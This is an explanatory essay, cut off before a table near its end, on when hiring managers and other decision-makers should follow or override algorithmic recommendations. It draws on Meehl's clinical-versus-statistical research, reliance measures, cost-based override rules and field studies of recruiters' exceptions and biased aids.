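# Why people follow or override algorithms in high-stakes decisions: hiring, professional judgement and public trust

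## When is it right to follow an algorithm, and when to override it?

Employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use *decision aids*, software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person makes the final decision. A judge may see a risk score before deciding on bail, a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis, and a recruiter may see a test result marked "hire" or "reject". None of them has to follow the recommendation, so the quality of their decisions depends both on how good the advice is and on what they do with it.

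A recruiter is assessing an applicant for a customer support job. The aid combines his online test answers and CV into a score of 41 out of 100. The employer's cut-off is 50, so the aid recommends rejection. When the recruiter interviewed him, she found him quick and patient, and learned that his internet connection had dropped halfway through the test. The dropped connection is *private information*, a relevant fact that the decision-maker has and the aid lacks. If she hires him, her decision is an *override*, because it departs from the aid's recommendation. Her employer has given her the authority to do this, which is called *discretion*.

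The employer could have programmed its application system to send a rejection letter to everyone who scored below 50, without human review. The decision would then be fully automated and exactly as accurate as the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, instead model a company that controls only the recommendation, while a hiring manager with private information, and perhaps his own preferences, makes the decision. The manager can correct the algorithm's mistakes or add new ones. They cite a review of 53 articles that each compare people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with the algorithm's help performed best in only 16. *Human oversight*, a rule or practice that has a person review an automated output and lets that person change it, depends on the hope that the person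 and the algorithm will do better together than either would alone.

Ideally, the recruiter would show *appropriate reliance*, following the aid when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Accepting incorrect advice is usually called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026, a review of how researchers measure reliance). Reliance here means behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

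The recruiter shows *algorithm aversion* if she gives the score of 41 less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than she would give the same estimate from a colleague. She shows *algorithm appreciation* if she gives it more weight because it comes from an algorithm and not from a person. *Automation bias* is accepting an aid's output without enough checking, and so repeating its errors. She would show it by rejecting the applicant without opening the file that mentions the dropped connection. *Selective adherence* is following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes or prefers. The recruiter works under *process accountability* if her employer makes her justify how she reached the decision, instead of judging her only by how the new employee turns out.

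### The case for the formula

Doubts about expert judgement are much older than hiring software. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set out the standard version of the question, which is whether an expert or a formula better predicts one of a few possible outcomes when both receive the same facts about a person. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later review of his work, he put this question at the centre of applied psychology. In "clinical" prediction, a specialist, who need not work in a clinic, combines the facts mentally. In "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction, a fixed rule combines them in the same way every time.

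Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. The facts fed into a formula could also include an expert's own observations, such as notes on a patient's behaviour. Meehl was comparing how well experts and formulas combine information, not how well they gather it.

In the earliest study that Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He gave each factor a 0 or a 1 and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess compared his rule, with a cut-off at ten factors, with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions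 that a man would keep to his parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the rule. Their predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the rule. The rule had to make a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many such comparisons, found that formulas rarely do worse than clinicians but often only match them. The best known, by Grove and colleagues (2000), covers 136 predictions. In Recht's summary, the formula was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the two were roughly level in 48 percent, and the clinician was clearly ahead in less than 6 percent. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covers 48 predictions. The formula was ahead in 52 percent of these,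 the two were level in 38 percent, and the clinician was ahead in 10 percent.

The most relevant figures for hiring come from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Each study included predictions made by formula and predictions made by expert judgement, both based on the same kind of information (test scores, interviews, exercises or school records). The paper measures accuracy as the correlation between the prediction and the later result, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

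| Later result | Combined by formula | Combined by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

Formulas predicted job performance more than 50 percent better than expert judgement did (a correlation of .44 against .28). Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring three in ten applicants can make about a quarter fewer correct hiring decisions by relying on judgement instead of a formula. But a formula always fits the sample it was built on better than it fits the next one, and under the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared on two of the five criteria, though it did not reverse. The analysis also covers only seventeen studies. The comparison, if anything, favoured the experts, who knew the jobs and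 organisations and in many cases had more information about the applicants than the formula used.

Kuncel and colleagues favour inconsistency as the explanation for why an expert with more information predicts worse than a formula. An expert counts past achievements heavily for one applicant and lightly for the next, and these shifts mostly turn out to be noise. When researchers estimate the average weights behind an expert's past judgements and apply them mechanically, the resulting formula predicts better than the expert, which supports this explanation. The expert's deviations from the formula could still contain real insight, but studies that looked for it typically found none or almost none.

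Recht accepts the evidence and argues that the result follows almost by definition from how Meehl scored decisions. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the data and 70 of them would do well. Hiring all of them gives 70 right decisions. A recruiter who rejects ten on a hunch unrelated to performance can expect 63 good hires and 3 correct rejections, for a total of 66 right decisions. If decisions are judged by their average accuracy and there is no information beyond the data, no one can expect to do better than the rule that follows the frequencies.

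Meehl described a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90 percent. Meehl replied that one should then count how often people who think they have spotted a broken leg turn out to be right. That seems correct, but it also shows the limit of the older research, which compares an expert with a formula. The recruiter with the score of 41 has both the formula's output and what she knows herself, and it is an open question whether she can tell when to rely on the score and when to rely on her own knowledge.

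### Measuring reliance

To study that, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the advice. Psychologists have long used a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" gives a first answer, sees the "advisor's" answer, and then gives a final one. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

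Suppose a recruiter expects an applicant to earn a performance rating of 60, an algorithm predicts 80, and she settles on 65. She has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the algorithm's prediction, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the prediction, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The measure is undefined when her first estimate matches the advice. It also doesn't take accuracy into account, so it is 0.25 whether the applicant later earns an 80 or a 50.

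For yes/no decisions the simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds a switch fraction, which looks only at cases where person and aid disagreed at first and counts how often the person went over to the aid. Neither measure distinguishes good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues therefore split the disagreements in two:

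- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

They leave out cases where a person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell from the outcome whether that person relied on the aid or on their own judgement.

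Suppose a recruiter and an algorithm each judge the same 100 applicants, yes or no, and we know the right answer for each one. They agree on 70 applicants and are right on 60 of them. They disagree on the other 30, where the algorithm is right on 18 and the recruiter on 12. After seeing the algorithm's advice, the recruiter follows it in 12 of the 18 cases where it is right, and keeps her own answer in 6 of the 12 cases where she is right.

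| Who decides | Right among the 70 agreed | Right among the 30 disputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Aid alone | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Recruiter with the aid | 60 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 78 |
| Perfect discernment | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/18, or 0.67, and her relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 0.5. She makes six more correct decisions with the aid than without it, but the employer could have had the same 78 correct decisions by letting the aid decide alone. Even if she always chose correctly between her own answer and the aid's, she would get only 90 right, because in ten cases both make the same mistake and she sees no disagreement.

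The recruiter's final decisions match the aid's in 88 cases: the 70 undisputed ones, the 12 where she rightly gave way and the 6 where she wrongly did. A second recruiter with the same first answers could also match the aid in 88 cases by giving way only in the 18 disputed cases where it is right, and she would score 90. A third could match it in 88 by giving way in all 12 disputed cases where it is wrong and in only 6 where it is right. She would score 66, which is worse than with no aid. An employer that monitors only how often its recruiters comply would see no difference between the three.

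Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyse the general case in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If an aid is right 70 percent of the time and a person follows 70 percent of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. They also prove that people who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones should never expect to beat the aid, however often they follow it. In the example, a recruiter who gave way in 18 of the 30 disputes at random would average 75.6. The first recruiter's 78 is slightly higher, so she can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones to some extent, but only well enough to match the aid.

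The two relative measures have to be read together. In the experiment that introduced them, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, then showed them an algorithm's verdict and let them revise their answers. When the verdict came without an explanation, relative self-reliance was about 72 percent and relative AI reliance about 30 percent. This means that people switched to wrong advice about 28 percent of the time and to right advice about 30 percent of the time. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the quality of the advice, so the researchers seem too generous in reading the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. When the verdict came with highlighted words that had influenced it, the gap widened, with people switching to wrong advice about 31 percent of the time and to right advice about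 39 percent.

Two features of this experiment limit how far its results apply to the workplace. The researchers chose reviews so that the algorithm was wrong on half of them, although its normal accuracy was 86 percent, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions lack this first step. When the recruiter opens the file, the 41 is already there, so one can count her overrides but has no record of what she would have decided alone.

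### When to override in a single case

The first recruiter overrode the aid 12 times and was right in 6 of those cases. Those 6 overrides corrected the aid's mistakes, but the other 6 replaced correct decisions with wrong ones, so the recruiter and the aid together were exactly as accurate as the aid would have been alone. By the same reasoning, overriding the aid in a single case makes sense only if the recruiter is more likely to be right than the aid.

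Let *p* be the chance that the recruiter is right and the aid wrong in the case before her, and suppose both kinds of error do the same amount of harm, *k*. The expected harm is *p* × *k* if she follows the aid and (1 − *p*) × *k* if she overrides it, so overriding does less expected harm when *p* is greater than one half.

In this rule, *p* is how often the recruiter is right *when the aid disagrees with her*, which in the example is 12 times in 30, or 40 percent. It is easy to use her overall accuracy of 72 percent instead, and she may feel that sure of herself. With nothing more to go on, she should follow the aid in all 30 disputes, even though she is a fairly good judge of applicants.

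To override well, she needs evidence that makes her more likely than not to be right in a particular case. Suppose that in 8 of the 30 disputes she knows a concrete fact that the aid lacks, and that she is right in 7 of those 8. If she overrides only in those 8, she gets 7 right and the aid gets 17 of the other 22 right, so the total rises to 84, which is higher than with twelve overrides. For the applicant who scored 41, the dropped connection may be such a fact, because it is a reason to think that the score measured the wrong thing. Her impression that he was quick and patient is a weaker reason to override, because the experts in the hiring studies often had extra information of that sort and still predicted worse than the formula.

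The two errors rarely cost the same. McLaughlin and Spiess give each its own price. Missing a good worker costs the value of that worker's output minus the cost of hiring; taking on a bad one costs the hiring expense minus whatever the worker does produce. Let *q* be the chance that the applicant would do well, given the score and everything else the recruiter knows. Hiring has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × the cost of a bad hire, and rejecting has an expected cost of *q* × the cost of a missed good one. Hiring is therefore the cheaper choice when

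*q* > cost of a bad hire / (cost of a bad hire + cost of a missed good hire)

If a bad hire and a missed good one cost the same, an applicant is worth hiring when his chance of doing well is above 50 percent. If a bad hire costs $30,000 and a missed good one $10,000, the threshold rises to 75 percent. A recruiter then needs to be more than 75 percent sure that an applicant will do well to hire him against the aid's advice, but a chance of failure above 25 percent is enough to reject someone the aid would hire. An employer with a short trial period and many empty desks might instead lose $5,000 on a bad hire and $15,000 on a missed good one. The recruiter should then hire the applicant who scored 41 if she thinks his chance of doing well is above 25 percent.

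If the employer has already built these costs into the cut-off, the aid may recommend rejecting applicants who will probably do well. With a cut-off of 0.75, for example, it will reject someone with a 60 percent chance of doing well. A recruiter who takes "reject" to mean "will probably fail", and overrides it because she thinks the applicant will probably succeed, is applying a lower cut-off rather than correcting an error in the aid. This mistake is hard to avoid when the aid does not show the underlying probability. The formula also uses the employer's costs, and a recruiter who fears blame for a bad hire may apply a stricter cut-off of her own.

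### The applicants nobody sees again

All of this assumes that somebody eventually learns who was right, which in hiring happens in only some cases. If the recruiter hires the applicant who scored 41, the employer will know in a year whether the override was a good idea. If she rejects an applicant who scored 85, he goes to work somewhere else, and his performance never enters the employer's records. Rejections on which the recruiter and the aid agree also leave almost no evidence of whether they were right.

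An employer therefore cannot fill in the table of 100 cases from its own files, and it cannot compute relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance for its recruiters. This is one reason experiments use tasks like spotting fake hotel reviews, where the answers are known. The missing outcomes also make a recruiter's record look better than it is. She sees her bad hires and may learn from them, but she doesn't find out which of the applicants she rejected would have done well.

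The gap also affects the evidence on formulas. An employer that hires only people who score above 50 can compare scores with job performance only for those people. Their scores vary less than the applicants' did, which shrinks the correlation between score and performance, an effect called range restriction. Kuncel and colleagues did not have the data to correct for it, and they think their figures probably understate both how well the predictions work and the formula's advantage.

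The people hired against the advice don't settle the matter either. Suppose ten applicants with scores in the forties got in because a recruiter knew something in their favour, and eight of them do well. This is evidence for the recruiter's judgement in those ten cases. It is very little evidence about the other applicants in the forties, for whom nobody had anything to add to the score, and an analyst who lowered the cut-off to 40 because of those eight could be badly disappointed. Field studies of managers' overrides have to deal with the same problem.

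## When hiring managers overrule a test, do they hire better people?

An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, so it can seldom check whether a single override was right. But it can compare managers who override often with managers who rarely do. Hoffman, Kahn and Li made this comparison in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), using records from 15 firms that had bought the same job test.

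The firms were all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. Hoffman and colleagues could not reveal the exact job, but they liken it to data entry, grading standardised tests and call-centre work. Each worker does essentially one task, alone. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes answering online questions about computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations that might come up at work. An algorithm based on how earlier workers' answers related to their later performance then rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest). In the sample, 48 percent of applicants were green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

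The main outcome is how long new workers stayed. Turnover is expensive in these jobs because the firms pay for several weeks of training, yet the median worker leaves after 99 days and one in six leaves within a month. Among workers who were hired with the test and had since left, those rated green had stayed 122 days on average, those rated yellow 110 and those rated red 92, so the ratings did predict how long workers stayed.

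The test reached different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired at a location before and after it arrived, using locations still without the test to account for other changes over the same months. They had data on almost 266,000 hires at 127 locations, about a third of them made after the test arrived. With all their controls, workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer, and the share who lasted a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. The increase in length of stay was smaller, about 14 percent, when they counted only jobs that had already ended. The firms had chosen to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help, so other employers might gain less.

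The recruiters remained free to ignore the test throughout, so the 25 percent gain does not show whether the firms would have gained more or less by making the test binding.

### Knowledge or bias?

A recruiter who hires a yellow applicant over a green one may know something that the test missed. She may also just like him, or have misread him in the interview. The employer sees the same thing in all these cases, which is a yellow hire with a green applicant left over. Hoffman and colleagues call such a hire an *exception*, and they built a simple model to work out what exceptions reveal. In the model, a recruiter values each applicant at

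(1 − *k*) × value to the firm + *k* × personal appeal

The recruiter estimates an applicant's value to the firm from the test colour and a private impression, which may be accurate or very noisy. Personal appeal is anything that attracts her to an applicant but has no bearing on his work, such as a shared hobby. The weight on personal appeal, *k*, runs from 0 for a recruiter who cares only about the firm's interest to 1 for one who ignores it. The paper calls *k* bias, but honest mistakes can also make it high, as when an overconfident interviewer wants the best worker but keeps misjudging people.

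Recruiters make more exceptions when their private impressions are more accurate, and also when they give more weight to their own preferences (a higher *k*). The first raises the average time their hires stay, and the second lowers it. Suppose greens stay 120 days on average. Ana makes exceptions only for yellows she knows something good about, and they stay 140 days. If two of her ten hires are exceptions and the rest are greens, her average is 124 days; with four exceptions, it is 128. Ben makes exceptions for yellows he happens to like, and they stay 100 days, so his average falls to 116 days with two exceptions and 112 with four.

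If all recruiters were like Ana, the ones who made the most exceptions would hire the people who stayed longest. If their hires instead stay the shortest, at least some of these recruiters must be biased or making mistakes. They may still have useful private information about applicants, but their preferences and mistakes can harm their hiring more than that information helps it.

### Counting exceptions

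Recruiters face different applicants, so a raw count of exceptions would be misleading. Someone whose applicants are all green cannot make any. Hoffman and colleagues therefore take each *pool*, meaning the applicants whom one recruiter is considering at one location in one month, and calculate

exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)] / the largest number the pool allows

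Here is a small invented pool in which a recruiter has four jobs to fill.

| | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hired | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not hired | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The yellow hire went ahead of three greens, and the red hire went ahead of three greens and two yellows, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8. The total would have been highest if the recruiter had filled the four jobs with both reds and two of the yellows. Each red would then have gone ahead of five greens and one yellow, and each yellow ahead of five greens, for a total of 12 + 10 = 22. Her exception rate is therefore 8/22, or 36 percent. If she had hired three greens and one yellow, it would have been 2/22, or 9 percent.

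The mean exception rate was 22 percent across almost 3,700 real pools averaging 260 applicants each. Rates also differed consistently between recruiters, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

The firms' records show who started work but not who received an offer, so the measure can count exceptions that recruiters never made. This matters for all the results that follow. Suppose the recruiter in the example had offered jobs to all five greens and three had turned her down. Her yellow hire would then not be an exception, and her red hire would have gone ahead of only two available yellows. The true count would be 2, but the formula would still give 8.

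### What happened to the exceptions

Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location who hired at similar rates and whose applicant pools were similar in size and in the share of applicants with each colour rating. A recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed about 6 percent less time. This estimate is barely significant at the 5 percent level, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

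A second comparison, between locations, supports the same conclusion. The test lengthened job stays by roughly 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10 percent at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Both comparisons use the average stay of everyone hired, including greens. A recruiter with poor judgement may choose weak greens as well as weak yellows, and in that case her exceptions partly reflect a wider problem that forbidding them would not fix. It is therefore useful to look at the exceptions themselves. Hoffman and colleagues could do this because recruiters sometimes hired a yellow applicant in one month and passed over a green one from the same pool, who then started work in a later month. The firm's records show how long both stayed.

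| Hired first, as an exception | Passed over, hired later | How much longer the passed-over person stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Green | about 4% (not statistically distinguishable from zero) |
| Red | Yellow | about 12% |
| Red | Green | about 14% |

The people recruiters hired first when they made exceptions didn't stay longer, so the recruiters don't seem to have known better than the test. Still, the paper's overall conclusion is a little harsh on the yellows. The difference was 4 percent and might be zero, which suggests that recruiters who picked a yellow over a green did about as well as the test would have. The case against hiring reds is much stronger.

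The comparison is also limited because it includes only passed-over applicants whom the recruiter later hired, and those were probably better prospects than the greens nobody ever hired. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that people who started later after applying were better workers in general. This makes it less likely that the late starters in the comparison were good workers who had been busy with another job when the recruiter first looked.

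### Other explanations

Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, though a recruiter might knowingly accept a short stay in return for fast work. Hoffman and colleagues had output per hour, such as calls handled in a call centre, for about a quarter of the hires, from six of the firms. The estimated difference in output was slightly negative, and precise enough to rule out all but a trivial gain. Workers who stayed longer also tended to produce more per hour, so the firms in this sample had little reason to trade one for the other. The data do not cover other qualities, such as honesty or being pleasant to work with, and there are no output figures for workers who left before finishing their training.

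The company that supplied the test had fitted it largely to predict who would leave, and advertised it for that purpose. Hoffman and colleagues judged the recruiters by the same outcome. That is fair if the employer's main worry is turnover, as it seems to have been here, but less fair for jobs where the employer wants several things besides staying.

Differences between applicant pools are another possible explanation. In a month when the green applicants happen to be weak, a good recruiter will hire more yellows, and all her hires may leave early because the whole pool was poor. Averaging over many pools reduces this problem, and the average recruiter in the study hired from 18. Recruiters would also have good reason to disregard the test if it worked less well at their location, but Hoffman and colleagues found that the colours predicted length of stay at all kinds of location, including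 those with many exceptions.

The missing job offers are harder to deal with. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where a recruiter is less likely to have run out of willing greens. The results held in these pools, which account for 84 percent of hires. But greens with better options elsewhere could still have turned down offers, and a recruiter with a poor phone manner might lose more of them than her colleagues do. She would then seem to make many exceptions because she was worse at persuading greens to accept.

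These checks make bias or error the most likely explanation, at least for the frequent overriders. They don't show that the firms should have hired strictly by colour, because no firm in the data did. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit exceptions, especially for recruiters who make many, but warn that this could demoralise recruiters and would hurt those with valuable knowledge of their own.

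### An algorithm that overrode recruiters at random

A stronger test would randomly move forward some applicants whom a recruiter wanted to reject, so that the employer could see outcomes it normally never sees. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind at a large multinational company hiring software engineers.

The company's experienced screeners normally read the résumés and decided who got an interview. The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications, several hundred thousand in all, to predict which candidates would receive an offer. The algorithm used only the résumé, including education, past employers, listed skills and the candidate's choice of words. In the experiment, it overrode a random selection of the screeners' decisions about whom to interview. The interviewers did not know whether a screener or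 the algorithm had picked each candidate.

Cowgill compared candidates whom only the algorithm wanted with candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners wanted. The first group was 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18 percent more likely to accept it. Those who joined the company were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The screeners had been turning away people who were better than many of those they let through. These people often came from less prestigious universities, had no referral from inside the company, or had no previous work experience.

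Because the company's screeners were inconsistent, Cowgill argues, an algorithm trained on the company's past decisions could find candidates they had overlooked. Suppose that non-traditional candidates pass 60 percent of their interviews and traditional ones pass 30 percent, and that a screener repeatedly chooses between one candidate of each kind for a single interview slot. The algorithm's training data show only whether a candidate got an offer, so anyone who was never interviewed counts as a failure.

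- If the screener picks the non-traditional candidate 40 percent of the time, 24 percent of all non-traditional candidates get an offer (0.4 × 0.6), compared with 18 percent of traditional ones (0.6 × 0.3). The algorithm learns to prefer the non-traditional candidates.
- If the screener picks the non-traditional candidate only 20 percent of the time, the figures are 12 percent and 24 percent. The algorithm learns the screener's prejudice and applies it every time, which is worse than the screener, who at least made some exceptions.

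In their meta-analysis, Kuncel and colleagues' favoured explanation for why experts predict worse than formulas was that experts are inconsistent. In Cowgill's model, this inconsistency also creates accidental experiments from which an algorithm can learn. A firm whose screeners were consistently prejudiced could not expect its algorithm to learn in the same way.

Cowgill also tested whether adding the screeners' judgement would improve the algorithm's predictions. When he combined the two to predict who would pass the interviews and accept an offer, almost all the weight went to the algorithm. He found no group of candidates for whom the screeners predicted better.

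The experiment overcomes the objection that managers' choices in the earlier study were not random, and it concerns a skilled job. But it was poorly suited to finding private information, because the screeners and the algorithm worked from the same résumés and the screeners had not yet met anyone. Unlike the algorithm, they could look up an unfamiliar university online or ask a friend about it, but none of them knew about anything like the dropped internet connection. Cowgill's result shows that the algorithm evaluated the contents of a résumé better than people did. It does not test the value of what a manager learns later, in conversation. The evidence also comes from one job at one location of one company.

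### Does an interview give people an advantage?

One would expect algorithms to do well at judging résumés, but interviews to suit people better. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University in Australia, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same job interviews. The interviews came from 1,019 real applicants in the United States who wanted work as programmers, web designers or content creators. Most recorded answers to five set questions. Four experienced recruiters watched or listened to the answers, while the AI tool received only a written transcript. Both used the same scoring scheme, and the recruiters did not know about the tool.

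About a year later, the researchers found roughly 80 percent of the applicants on LinkedIn and tested how well each score predicted what had happened to them since. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for an applicant who scored one standard deviation higher, with each score used on its own.

| Outcome after about a year | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
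| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Employed (only those unemployed when they applied) | 7.9 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 (not significant) |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI tool predicts later success substantially better than recruiters do. Their results consistently favor the AI, but "substantially" is too strong. The AI score explained about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' score explained less than 1 percent. For the first two outcomes, the difference between the AI and the recruiters is significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference is clearest for senior job titles, but the researchers added that outcome after registering their plan, and some applicants may already have had a senior title when they applied. Finding a new job within a year is also an imprecise measure of how well someone would have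 done in the job they applied for.

The more relevant result for overrides is that, once the AI score was known, the recruiter's score of the same interview added almost nothing to the prediction of a new job. This was true even though the recruiters had heard the applicants' voices and in many cases seen their faces. Another program's score of the applicants' CVs, which were new material, improved the prediction somewhat.

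The recruiters' scores point to some possible reasons. Recruiters tended to give an applicant's other four answers much the same score as the first. Their later scores correlated with the first at above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell applicants apart. Their scores also became less predictive as the day went on. A recruiter who forms her view in the first two minutes has much less private information after a long interview than she probably thinks.

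The recruiters in this study never saw the AI's scores, so they had no chance to override them. The study compares two separate judgements that an employer might combine. A recruiter who had seen the AI's score might have listened differently, perhaps by looking for an explanation if the score was surprising, or might have stopped paying attention.

### Recruiters who skip the recommendations

A recruiter can also ignore an algorithm's recommendations before she knows whether she disagrees with them. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. (Kaya works at Jobindex.) In 21,695 of them,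 or 37 percent, the recruiter skipped the recommendations and went straight to her own search.

Kaya and Bogers examined who produced the more gender-balanced lists. They divided the share of women in the database who made a list by the share of men who did, so 1 means equal chances and anything lower means women were under-represented.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
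|---|---|
| The recommender alone (its top candidates) | 0.70 |
| The recruiter alone, skipping the recommendations | 0.81 |
| The recruiter, after looking at the recommendations | 0.85 |

The recruiters contacted relatively more women than the recommender would have, although Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiter and recommender together produce the fairest lists, and that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts". The data support this second conclusion much less well. Recruiters decided for each job whether to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. If they tended to skip the recommendations for construction jobs, for example, the lists they made alone would contain fewer women whatever the recommender contributed.

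The recommender's own lists suggest that something like this happened. In jobs where recruiters used the recommendations, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 before any recruiter was involved. The ratio for all jobs was 0.70, which implies roughly 0.68 for jobs where recruiters didn't use the recommendations. The two groups of jobs therefore already differed by about 0.03, while the whole advantage of recruiter and recommender together over the recruiter alone is 0.04. Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the list in a random sample of jobs.

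The ratios also use everyone in the database as the baseline, not only people qualified for the job. A month with many vacancies for electricians will lower the ratio even if nobody treats women unfairly. Kaya and Bogers could not see who was eventually hired, so their figures can't show whether skipping the recommendations led employers to hire better or worse workers.

In the Monash study, men made up 59 percent of the interviewed applicants, 48 percent of the AI tool's top quarter and 63 percent of the recruiters' top quarter. Recruiters who departed from this tool would therefore tend to bring in fewer women, whereas those at Jobindex who depart from the recommender tend to bring in more. An employer cannot assume that human review makes a shortlist fairer without checking its own tool and recruiters.

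### When a departure adds information

Together, these studies are a reason to override a test only on a concrete fact that it lacks, like the dropped internet connection. Having met the applicant is not enough. The recruiters at the 15 firms had interviews as well as the test, and those who departed from the test most still had the worst results. The Monash recruiters turned impressions like "quick and patient" into scores, and those scores added almost nothing to the AI's.

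Recruiters also need stronger evidence to depart further from the test. When they chose a yellow candidate over a green one, the difference in test results was modest, and what they knew about the candidate roughly made up for it. A red rating was a much clearer warning, and recruiters who overrode it mostly made worse choices than the test.

A manager who overrules a test is more likely to improve on it if she finds out how her decisions turn out. The recruiters in *Discretion in Hiring* generally did not supervise the people they hired, so someone with a mistaken theory of what makes a good worker had little chance to discover it. A manager who works alongside her hires sees at least some of her mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect discretion to be more valuable there and in complex or collaborative jobs, where a test measures less of what matters. They point to research on scientific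 grants, in which reviewers' judgements of proposals contained information that CVs and other quantitative measures lacked. But Cowgill's study of software engineers shows that human judgement is not better just because the work is skilled. None of these studies has tested the case most favourable to the manager, in which she will supervise the new employee, has concrete information that the test lacks, and writes it down before she overrules the test.

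## Why do people follow advice that is wrong or biased?

In the field study of 15 firms, the recruiters who departed from the test most often had the worst results. But employers usually keep a person in charge to catch the aid's mistakes. Two large hiring experiments examined whether people stop an aid that favours one group of applicants, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people copied the aid's bias almost exactly. In the other, they largely ignored the aid, yet its bias still changed whom they chose.

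### Ticks and crosses

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for eight well-paid occupations, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight badly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three men to interview. Names and membership of student and cultural associations suggested that two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. For each job, the researchers gave these four the work histories that other volunteers had rated most similarly. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. They also discarded some in which the advice contained an error, which left 1,526 scenarios.

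In each of these scenarios, the participant chose three of four roughly equal candidates, so one group always got two places and the other got one. Someone with no preference for either group would give White candidates two places about half the time.

A simulated AI put a green tick beside the candidates it recommended and a red cross beside the others. Participants did one scenario without it and then three with it, in random order. When its advice was neutral, the AI ticked one candidate from each group. When its advice was severely biased, it ticked both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate level of bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured White candidates when ranking similar résumés. The simulated AI favoured either White candidates or the other group at that rate.

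The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates.

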